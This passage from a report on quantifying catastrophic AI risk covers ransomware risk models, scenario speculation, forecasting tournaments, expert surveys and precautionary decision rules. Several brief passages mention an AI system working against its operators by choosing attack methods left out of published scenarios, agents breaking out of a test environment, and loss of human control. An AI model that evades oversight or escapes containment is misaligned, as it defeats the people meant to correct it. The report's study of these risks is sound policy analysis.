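| Chance of encrypting the data | 80% (60% to 90%) | 82% (69% to 93%) | 84% (69% to 95%) |
| Recovery cost per attack | $650,000 ($300,000 to $1.5 million) | $700,000 ($280,000 to $1.8 million) | $760,000 ($380,000 to $1.5 million) |

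The most likely values change little, but some ranges are very wide. If AI changed only the number of groups, the range for October 2025 would put yearly harm anywhere from $38 million to $590 million. The chance of the initial break-in is almost as uncertain, at 18% to 93%.

Nine human experts assessed the same scenario and expected AI to increase the harm much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases over ten times as much. The two groups mostly agreed about the probabilities, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities, such as the number of groups, were up to 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, lowering three of them by 70% each makes the result about 37 times smaller.

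Some results probably come from the procedure rather than from AI's effects. In two of the nine scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the best AI of October 2025 appeared to reduce the harm. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's, which removed some of the worst cases and so lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet.

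The model also assumes that criminals have full use of the AI, without safeguards, and that defenders don't improve their own methods in response. Both assumptions push the estimate up. Murray and colleagues didn't model rare, extremely costly attacks separately, which may push it down, because they expect the damage per attack to be fat-tailed. The test scores are also out of date. AI models have become much better at hacking since October 2025, so the last column is probably the better guide to late 2026. But once an AI model can solve every task, its score and the estimated risk can't rise any further.

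All of this concerns harm far below the scale of a global catastrophe. The $102 million is spread over about 128 successful attacks a year. In the worst sabotage scenario, an attack cuts power to about a million customers and costs billions of dollars. A model of a global catastrophe would need further steps, such as a blackout that spreads across continents or leads to war, and there are no ransom payments or insurance claims to base estimates of those steps on.

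### Dark speculation

A risk model can include only the scenarios that somebody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has imagined. They want institutions to imagine as many of the third kind as possible. Otherwise people tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

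Carpenter and colleagues take their example from terrorism insurance. The US Treasury sends insurers a detailed description of a hypothetical attack, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over central Atlanta on a Tuesday morning. The description gives the street corner, the wind direction and the area affected, and the insurers calculate what they would have to pay. Carpenter and colleagues propose doing the same for AI. One team would write a detailed scenario, and a separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, would estimate its probability and cost. The organisers would add the result to the total for all known risks, publish it and commission the next scenario.

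The writers and the underwriters have to be separate because a vivid story can seem more likely than it is. Each added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to happen exactly as told. Underwriters who did not help write the story can more easily conclude that its probability is close to zero, so the process could reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency.

Carpenter and colleagues also built a mathematical model of the process. The expected yearly loss from a type of catastrophe is λ × ξ, where λ is the number of events per year and ξ is the average loss per event. Without systematic speculation, an analyst notices an imaginable catastrophe only with probability π, and so on average underestimates the expected loss by (1 − π) × λ × ξ. As an invented example, an AI-driven failure of the payment system that happened once in 200 years and cost $50 billion would have an expected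 loss of $250 million a year. If analysts had a 20% chance of thinking of it, they would on average leave out $200 million of that. They would also underestimate how much losses could vary from year to year. In the model, speculation helps most at the beginning, before ordinary analysts have caught up, and it should continue until another round would cost more than it was worth.

The result follows almost directly from the assumptions. The model defines the ordinary analyst as someone who overlooks risks, and its main results assume that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. To explain how underwriters correct exaggerated scenarios, it assumes that they become more sceptical as the exaggeration grows. If underwriters were consistently too frightened or too relaxed, adding scenarios would not correct the total. The model is more useful for specifying what the process needs in order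 to work than as evidence that it does work.

It also assumes that one catastrophe doesn't make the next more likely, that the average loss is finite, and that each round of speculation is independent of the others. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks often come in series, because many people exploit a new weakness at once, and that a failed power grid can bring down other systems. Clauset's analysis of wars casts doubt on whether a few scenarios could establish the average loss.

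An AI system working against its operators might read the published scenarios and choose a method that isn't among them, a problem that terrorism insurers face to a lesser degree. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret, although this would also hide them from people who could use them to prepare.

### Why nobody can list every failure

In September 2026, Jackson, Raman and colleagues published the findings of a workshop at which 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance discussed what AI risk models still lack. One basic problem is that the traditional method requires analysts to specify in advance how a system can fail. This suits a reactor, which has a fixed set of pumps, valves and pipes with known functions, but an AI model has no comparable set of parts. People use it for tasks its developer never considered, it can produce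 errors that look like correct answers, and a new version may have abilities that the last one lacked. The harm also depends on how people use the model and how others respond.

The ATT&CK catalogue gives cybersecurity analysts a shared list of an attacker's steps, but there is no equivalent for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control. Participants therefore thought that many existing models might give only a lower limit on the total risk, because they add up only the scenarios someone chose to include. Analysts can use a lower limit to show that a danger is serious, or which of the known routes is the most dangerous, but not to show that a system is safe, which a regulator who sets a maximum acceptable risk needs to know.

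### Checking a model without a catastrophe

Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but nobody can check a model of an AI catastrophe this way, and the model is meant to help prevent the event that would test it. The workshop suggested partial checks. Analysts can vary each input to see which ones change the answer, then concentrate on getting those right. They can also see whether the most important factors keep the same ranking when different experts supply the estimates. A model that passes these checks is consistent but may still be wrong.

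Testing individual steps is more informative. A model of a biological attack might assume that AI doubles a novice's chance of completing the laboratory work. A randomised trial like the one by Hong and colleagues could test that assumption directly, though such trials cover only one step at a time.

Participants also expected the field to need several competing risk models, as in climate science and weather forecasting. If models with different structures give similar answers, the result is more credible. Models may also support the same decision even when their totals differ. One might put the yearly damage at $100 million and another at $1 billion, but both might show that better backups prevent more of it than staff training does. The common-cause problem applies here too, since models that rely on the same experts or test scores can all be wrong together. Simulated experts are a particular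 concern because they use AI models to estimate the danger from AI models.

### Who should maintain the models

Some participants thought that AI developers, who know their own systems best, should have to produce at least a basic risk model for them, and that outside evaluators should check and challenge it using their own information. Jackson and colleagues add that no organisation should sell services to a developer and later audit that developer's models. An international body could compare the results, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate research. But participants warned that governments and companies with an interest in low estimates would press such a body to produce them, and Jackson and colleagues believe the climate panel has tended to understate the pace of change.

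Keeping a risk model up to date matters more for AI than for reactors, which change little from year to year. Participants favoured revising a model whenever important evidence appeared, such as a much more capable AI system or a new type of attack, not only on fixed dates. To do this, its maintainers would need a list of every assumption and the evidence for it. For example, the SaferAI ransomware model's estimates for "the best AI" describe systems that are now more than a year old, but the model lists the scores it used, so anyone can see which parts need new estimates.

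The maintainers would also need information that companies and governments prefer to keep private, including incident reports and records of how criminals use AI. The workshop suggested publishing a model's general structure but sharing sensitive details only with trusted bodies. It also suggested legally protecting people who disclose a danger in good faith before anyone has fixed it. Too much secrecy would weaken the checks, however, because outsiders cannot challenge estimates they haven't seen.

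### False precision

Critics of these models object that a number such as $102 million suggests knowledge that nobody has. Workshop participants worried that a very detailed model could create "a false sense of accuracy" when its inputs are little better than guesses. More detail can even make a model worse, since every extra step requires another estimate. The summary of the Reactor Safety Study, for example, gave the public a memorable comparison with meteorites, but the researchers greatly underestimated the uncertainty behind it. People also tend to leave out the ranges when they repeat numbers.

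Murray and colleagues reply that vague language hides the same guesses. If an analyst says that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime, almost any outcome will seem to fit. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and damage doesn't change the following year, everyone can see that something is wrong with the model. Numbers also show where experts disagree. If the human and simulated experts had said only that AI makes ransomware worse, nobody would have noticed that they largely agreed about the probabilities but not about quantities such as the number of attackers.

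This defence is convincing for ransomware, where new figures arrive every year. It is weaker for a global catastrophe, because a wrong prediction of a one-in-10,000 yearly risk would almost certainly go unnoticed for a lifetime. The models can still show where people disagree, but events will not settle those disagreements. If an AI developer used such a figure to argue that its system was safe, the chance that the model was wrong could easily outweigh the figure, as it did in Ord and colleagues' calculations.

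How much the false precision matters depends on what people do with the number. The Reactor Safety Study's total was unreliable, but its trees correctly drew attention to small leaks and operators' mistakes. Someone deciding which safeguard to strengthen could use an AI risk model whose total was wrong by a factor of ten, as long as the errors didn't change the order of the options. Deciding to release a system because its estimated risk is just below a legal limit would require a far more accurate total, which no current AI risk model can provide.

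## Forecasts and surveys of experts

Modellers often ask experts to estimate the steps in a risk model that nobody has measured. Researchers can also ask directly for the overall risk, such as the chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Answers to such questions range from about one in a million to 95%. How far they can be trusted depends partly on whether the people who gave them have been right about things that others can check.

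### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, had 169 people estimate the chances of various global catastrophes and debate their estimates. Eighty were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. The other 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts about events usually less than two years ahead.

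Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, moved into mixed teams, and read another team's arguments before giving their final forecasts. The institute paid participants for persuading others. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100.

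| Cause | Catastrophe, experts | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, experts | Extinction, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |
| AI | 12% | 2.1% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear war more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, and experts thought the opposite. But both groups considered AI the most likely of the three risks to cause extinction. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by AI was 18% of their median for an AI catastrophe, compared with 2% for nuclear war. They evidently expected an AI catastrophe to be much harder for humanity to survive than a nuclear war, although dividing one median by another gives only a rough idea of what individuals believed.

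The debate changed few minds, even among the most active participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The format may partly explain this. In the discussion below the announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the details had faded. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters.

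*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024) describes a smaller project that gave the two sides a better chance to persuade each other. It brought together 22 people who were either very worried about AI or very sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group changed its forecast much. Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but expected one of the most useful they found to close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics put the chance of AI severely harming humanity within the next thousand years at 30%, not far from the worried group's 40%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon such harm could come.

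The tournament's participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pathogens too. There would be little reason to expect this if they disagreed only about how AI works, so they may also have disagreed about something more general.

### What the first 38 answers showed

By 2025, the institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Forecasters had been too optimistic about green technology and too cautious about AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

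| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. They were not independent, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have been wrong about all four. Each group's errors in the table are therefore closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones, and the superforecasters' mistake was larger than the experts'.

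Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical forecaster was no more accurate than a simple rule predicting either no change or a continuation of the current trend. These rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

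The institute had hoped to use forecasters' short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust. If the most accurate forecasters had mostly been the more worried ones, or mostly the less worried ones, that would have been some evidence about the risk itself. But the correlations between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk were all close to zero, so forecasters' records on questions about 2024 did not help show whose estimates for 2100 to believe.

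Later forecasts repeated the error about pace. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies had expected slightly too much. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd himself forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year, but they had reached 94% by September.

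These results are about how fast AI improves, and a person can expect very capable AI without expecting it to kill anyone. They are relevant to the risk only if faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely. The institute has since asked forecasters directly whether it does.

### The expert panel's forecasts in 2026

In 2025, the institute set up a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters, with a sample of the public for comparison. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Asking the same people repeatedly shows whether events change their minds.

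The forecasts of experts and superforecasters have converged somewhat. In spring 2026, a panel of both groups returned to a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rank at level 7 and electricity at level 8. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between them by about half in nine months. The panel also predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May.

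The panel's next survey, from 19 May to 10 June, covered catastrophic risk. Panellists estimated the chance that AI would cause the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. They did so for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers:

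| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves society less time to adapt. Some gave low figures because they expected society to learn from smaller disasters and adopt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

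In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The institute also calculated how much of each expert's total risk was due to AI. The median share was 67% if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so entangled with the other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. The share therefore depends partly on how an expert defines a catastrophe due to AI. If a faulty AI warning system started a nuclear war, one expert might attribute the war to AI and another to nuclear weapons.

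A single overall figure would require a probability for each scenario, and the panel's best-known number isn't such a probability. The institute had reported that experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance by 2030. Critics pointed out, in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, that the experts had instead estimated what share of panellists would choose that scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. An expert could answer 23% either because they were certain that 23% of panellists would choose it or because they saw a 23% chance that all of them would. The institute corrected the wording of its report.

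### Whether AI is a low-probability risk

The label "low-probability, high-impact" fits an AI catastrophe less well than it fits a large asteroid impact, by the panel's figures. The panel's lower figure for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 2%, about 2,700 times Willis and colleagues' estimate of the chance that a three-kilometre asteroid will strike by then. It is also about four times the chance of a supervolcanic eruption over the same period, and many such eruptions might each kill far less than a tenth of humanity.

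The word "unlikely" fits these risks better over short periods. A 10% risk spread evenly over the years to 2100 is about 1 in 700 a year, and a 2% risk is about 1 in 3,700. A politician with a four-year term could reasonably call either unlikely. But most people alive today will live through several decades of the risk, and few would call a 10% chance of dying in surgery low.

Estimates also depend on the harm. The median expert on the panel gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The public gave 35%. Assuming such an event happens, experts gave even odds that it would come by 2035. They most often expected it to arise from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The superforecasters of 2022 put the chance of extinction by AI much lower, at about 1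 in 260.

All of these figures are opinions. They show that most informed people who have thought about the question don't consider an AI catastrophe remote, but they don't show that these people are right. Surveys of other groups give quite different numbers.

### Who answers

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran the largest survey to ask AI researchers for probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers.

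About 15% of the researchers contacted took part. Grace and colleagues offered payment so that people with no special interest in the subject would reply, and they found that most groups responded at similar rates. This cannot rule out that, within each group, more worried researchers were more likely to answer.

People who sought out the subject give much higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to the audience of an event on AI risk at Harvard University, and the mean answer before the event was 50.5%. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in existential risk and AI safety gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. People who enter this field or attend such an event usually already think the danger might be real. They may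 also know more about it than other researchers do, so their high estimates can't be treated as bias alone.

The same problem affects the 2022 tournament. About 42% of its experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as one of the world's most important problems. Part of the gap between the two groups may therefore be between people inside and outside that movement.

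Experts' views also vary by employer. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading companies that it would lead to explosive progress. Company researchers see unreleased systems, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also work among people who have bet their careers on rapid progress, which may bias their views.

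*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) also posed the 2023 question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, and 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among researchers. This agreement is weak evidence, because the models learned from much the same text, probably including the surveys of human experts.

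### How wording moves the answer

Grace and colleagues gave randomly chosen groups different versions of their question. The median answer was 5% for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in general, and 10% when the question specified people's inability to control advanced AI as the cause. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause these outcomes, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. The general question had no time limit, but a version limited to the next 100 years also had a median of 5%.

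AI Impacts, which ran the survey, presents this as a strength in its *FAQ*, since four different wordings all produced medians of at least 5%. That is fair evidence that researchers take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that they can tell 5% from 10%. Answers about timing varied far more with the wording. Researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when asked when every occupation would be automated, they put even odds at 2116.

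Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, including the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, object to how the questions frame the subject. Asking for the probability of extinction may lead people to treat it as a real possibility even if they would never have raised it themselves. In a survey without that prompt, described in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. It concluded that existential threats were not the main worry for most of them. The two surveys are compatible, because someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of widespread disinformation could well name disinformation.

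Public arguments often compare answers to different questions. In September 2026, the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects the figures other researchers then gave. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, wrote of "about a 50% chance we all die" because of AI smarter than people. These three estimates cover different periods and rest on different assumptions about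 what governments do.

The meaning of "catastrophe" also varies between studies. In June 2026, the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* announced a survey of 272 AI experts, conducted with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Preprint warns of catastrophic AI risks if no action is taken* reports that the experts considered 24 categories of risk and, for five of them, put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10% even if developers and governments took practical precautions. The forecasting panel put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 1%, even assuming rapid AI progress, but it counted only events that kill a tenth of humanity.

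Some surveys do not ask for probabilities. In November, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In September, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reported that most of the national security experts it surveyed thought the risk of an AI catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of AI leadership. Such answers are easier to give than a probability and bear more directly on what to do. But they depend on both how great people think the danger is and how much risk they would accept, so two people who agree about the danger can answer differently.

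### Why small probabilities are hard to elicit

In a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament, the typical estimate of the chance of extinction was about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds (one in so many) instead of a percentage. Some of the difference may have come from the examples of very unlikely events that people saw alongside the question. Still, people with firm beliefs about the risk would not have given such different answers because of the format.

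When asked for a percentage, people tend to choose numbers between 1 and 99, and many use 1% to mean "almost certainly not". When asked for odds, they think of rare events such as lottery wins and lightning strikes. Experts and superforecasters are used to probabilities and are probably less affected, but the effect is so large that it could still distort their answers considerably. The tournament's forecasts of extinction by AI also varied enormously, from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, excluding seven people who answered zero.

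Careless answers also push small averages upwards, since a probability cannot go below zero. Suppose that 95 of 100 respondents think the risk is 0.1%, and the other five misread the question and answer 50%. The mean is then 2.6%, or 26 times what nearly everyone believes. The median stays at 0.1%, which is one reason to prefer medians. But the median would also stay at 0.1% if the five had special knowledge and were right.

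Practice would help forecasters if they could find out how accurate they had been. Someone who often forecasts 70% soon learns whether those events happen about 70% of the time. But by the 3/n rule, about 100 similar risks would have to pass without a disaster before anyone could reject the experts' 3% estimate for extinction by AI in favour of the superforecasters' 0.38%, and nobody can run that test on extinction. Forecasters could practise on rare events that recur, such as industrial explosions or bank failures, but the skill might not carry over to AI.

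### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should give these estimates no weight. They argue that forecasters have only personal judgement, because there are no past cases to count and no theory to calculate from, and that nobody has shown that anyone's judgement is good at predicting such risks. They also think the published figures are probably too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to study its dangers. Finally, they make the political argument that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, which an expert's intuition does not provide.

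Narayanan does not object to forecasting as such, and co-wrote the paper that introduced the expert panel. Most of the panel's questions are about outcomes such as test scores and cybercrime losses, where forecasters find out within a few years whether they were right.

Much of the evidence supports doubts about these estimates. Debate didn't bring the two sides closer together, accuracy on short-run questions didn't show which side to believe, and changing the question format shifted the public's answers by a factor of a million. These methods cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 3% risk, so they cannot support a rule whose justification depends on that difference.

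But unreliable estimates can be too high or too low. The selection of worried experts probably raises them, while forecasters' tendency to underestimate AI progress probably lowers them, since the panel's figures are much higher if progress is rapid. Discarding the estimates doesn't reduce the risk to zero. A minister who decides that AI needs no special rules is still judging how likely a catastrophe is, in a way that is harder for others to see.

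A rough figure can also be enough to justify alarm. In *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that even a 5% chance of killing everyone should cause extreme alarm. Though their own estimates are very high, they complain that people in Silicon Valley trade these probabilities like baseball cards. The complaint is a good one. They point out that one person may give a high figure because they think the world cannot prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think it can but won't. These beliefs call for different policies, and the number alone doesn't show which one a person holds.

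The comparisons are probably more reliable than the totals. If a forecaster's figures are all three times too high, the error cancels out when the institute divides that person's answer for rapid progress by their answer for slow progress. Rapid progress could therefore make a catastrophe roughly five times as likely, as the forecasts imply, even if 2% and 10% are both badly wrong. That ratio could still be wrong if most forecasters share a mistaken belief about why speed matters.

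As with risk models, some decisions need less precision than others. If a safeguard were worth its cost when the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was above 1%, either of the panel's figures, 2% or 10%, would justify adopting it. If it were worth its cost only above 5%, the decision would depend on which figure was closer to the truth, and the government would need better evidence than a survey.

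## Precaution when the probabilities are uncertain

Governments have to decide what to do about AI while experts' estimates of the danger still differ by a factor of a thousand or more, and doing nothing is also a decision. Economists use "risk" to mean that people know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and "uncertainty" to mean that they don't. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on what the possible outcomes are. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for these situations. All of them call for action against a grave threat before anyone has established its probability, but they differ greatly in how much they require a government to give up.

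### From expected value to maximin

Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the least demanding rule, a government takes a precaution if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. The philosopher Huw Price (2023) points out an often overlooked consequence in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, which is that the more disastrous a possible failure, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. If a government ignores hazards with an expected toll below ten deaths a year, it can ignore a hazard that would kill 1,000 people when the yearly probability is below 1 in 100. For a hazard that would kill 800 million, the probability has to be below 1 in 80 million.

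A fixed probability cut-off ignores how much harm a hazard would do. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that officials judge less likely than once in 100,000 years. A hazard at that limit that would kill everyone on Earth has an expected toll of about 80,000 deaths a year.

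In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) recommends precautions against the worst case whenever a catastrophe is possible. His reasons are that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss, that politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and that the probabilities may be unknown. A government that followed this principle might pay $2 billion to prevent an expected loss of $1 billion, much as households pay more for insurance than they expect to claim. There would still be a limit to how much it would pay.

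The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, whatever the probabilities. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, the maximin choice, B, is sensible. But if A were almost certain to pay the $100, many people would reasonably prefer it.

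The rule can also be very expensive. Sunstein imagines a society that faces up to 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and as many lesser dangers, some of them 90% likely. If it followed maximin, it might spend everything on the first few catastrophes and have nothing left for even the likely dangers. In an earlier article, *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein called the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, though attractive under certain conditions.

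Two cautious rules can recommend opposite actions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would harm animals that drink the water. Suppose the death of the lake counts as a loss of 12 and the harm to the animals as a loss of 5. If people treat the lake and it dies anyway, they lose 17, and if they do nothing, they lose at most 12, so maximin favours doing nothing. Another rule, minimax regret, minimises how much worse off people could be than if they had made the best choice. Doing nothing could leave them 7 worse off, if treatment would have saved the lake, but treatment could leave them only 5 worse off, so this rule favours treatment. Similarly, people who want to slow AI down and people who fear losing its benefits can both call themselves cautious.

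### Gardiner's conditions

Gardiner defends maximin only for cases that meet four conditions, most of which he took from the philosopher John Rawls. The table applies them to a permanent ban on advanced AI and to a much smaller measure, 60 days of testing before each major release.

| Condition | Permanent ban | 60 days of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has reliable probabilities | Partly met | Partly met |
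| People care little about the gains they would give up | Not met | Mostly met |
| The rejected option could have an unacceptable outcome | Met | Met |
| The threat is realistic | Met for some routes | Met for some routes |

Sunstein doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing between a 10% and a 60% chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years. But he also thinks that total ignorance is rare and that regulators can usually give a range. If a government is willing to put the risk between 1% and 10%, it can do the cost-benefit calculation at both ends and may not need maximin. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) gives another reason not to rest the case for precaution too heavily on ignorance of the probabilities. It bases precaution on risk-avoidance, which means giving more weight to worse outcomes even when their probabilities are known, so a perfectly reliable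 forecast of 5% would not remove the case for caution.

A ban most clearly fails the condition about gains. Sunstein says that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A 60-day delay would give up far less. The condition about unacceptable outcomes is also harder for a ban to meet than the table suggests, because the ban's own worst case must be tolerable, and countries might go to war over enforcing it.

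There is some evidence that such threats are realistic. Agents have already broken out of a test environment, and RAND's team could not rule out extinction by engineered disease. But Sunstein points out that anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic already considers it improbable, so Gardiner's rule still needs some judgement about likelihood.

Critics say the rule becomes trivial when people apply it only where precautions cost little, since everyone would pay $1 to avoid a possible catastrophe. This is a fair philosophical objection, but it matters less in practice because governments often neglect cheap precautions. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues more broadly that no single rule matches people's intuitions about when to be careful, and the lake example gives that view some support.

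### A break-even calculation

Break-even analysis avoids the need for a precise probability by asking how much a measure would have to achieve to be worth its cost. The following example rests on three assumptions:

- The measure costs the world $1 trillion in total.
- The catastrophe would kill 800 million people, a tenth of humanity.
- Preventing one death is worth $2 million.

The loss would then be 800 million × $2 million, or $1,600 trillion. The measure pays for itself if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 in 1,600, or about 0.06 percentage points. If the risk is 10%, removing less than a hundredth of it is enough, and if the risk is 2%, the measure has to remove about a thirtieth. Someone who puts the risk below 1 in 1,600 should reject the measure even if it would eliminate the risk.

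American agencies value a life at about $10 million, and using that figure would lower the break-even point to 1 in 8,000. The example uses a lower figure because most people in the world have much less money to spend on safety, though many would object to valuing lives by income at all. Other changes raise the break-even point.

| Change to the example | Total cost | Cut in risk needed if the measure works |
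|---|---|---|
| None | $1 trillion | 1 in 1,600 |
| Economic benefits worth $3 trillion are lost | $4 trillion | 1 in 400 |
| Medical advances that would prevent 1% of all deaths arrive a year late | $2.2 trillion | 1 in 710 |
| The measure has only a 25% chance of working | $1 trillion | 1 in 400 |
| All three | $5.2 trillion | 1 in 76 |

With all three changes, the measure has to cut the risk by 1.3 percentage points. That is two thirds of a 2% risk but about an eighth of a 10% risk, so the choice between the expert panel's two forecasts for 2100 matters again. If the catastrophe were 30 years away and the government discounted future losses by 3% a year, the required cut would rise to 3.2 points, which is more than the entire 2% risk. A government can use break-even analysis to decide easy cases and, in hard ones, to identify the assumptions the decision depends on.

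In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) calculates the best amount for a country to spend if it can choose any amount. He starts from COVID-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's national income in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. For AI, he assumes a 1% risk of extinction within ten years, that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that a full year's national income would achieve half of that reduction. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of national income every year for the decade, even if people place no value on future generations.

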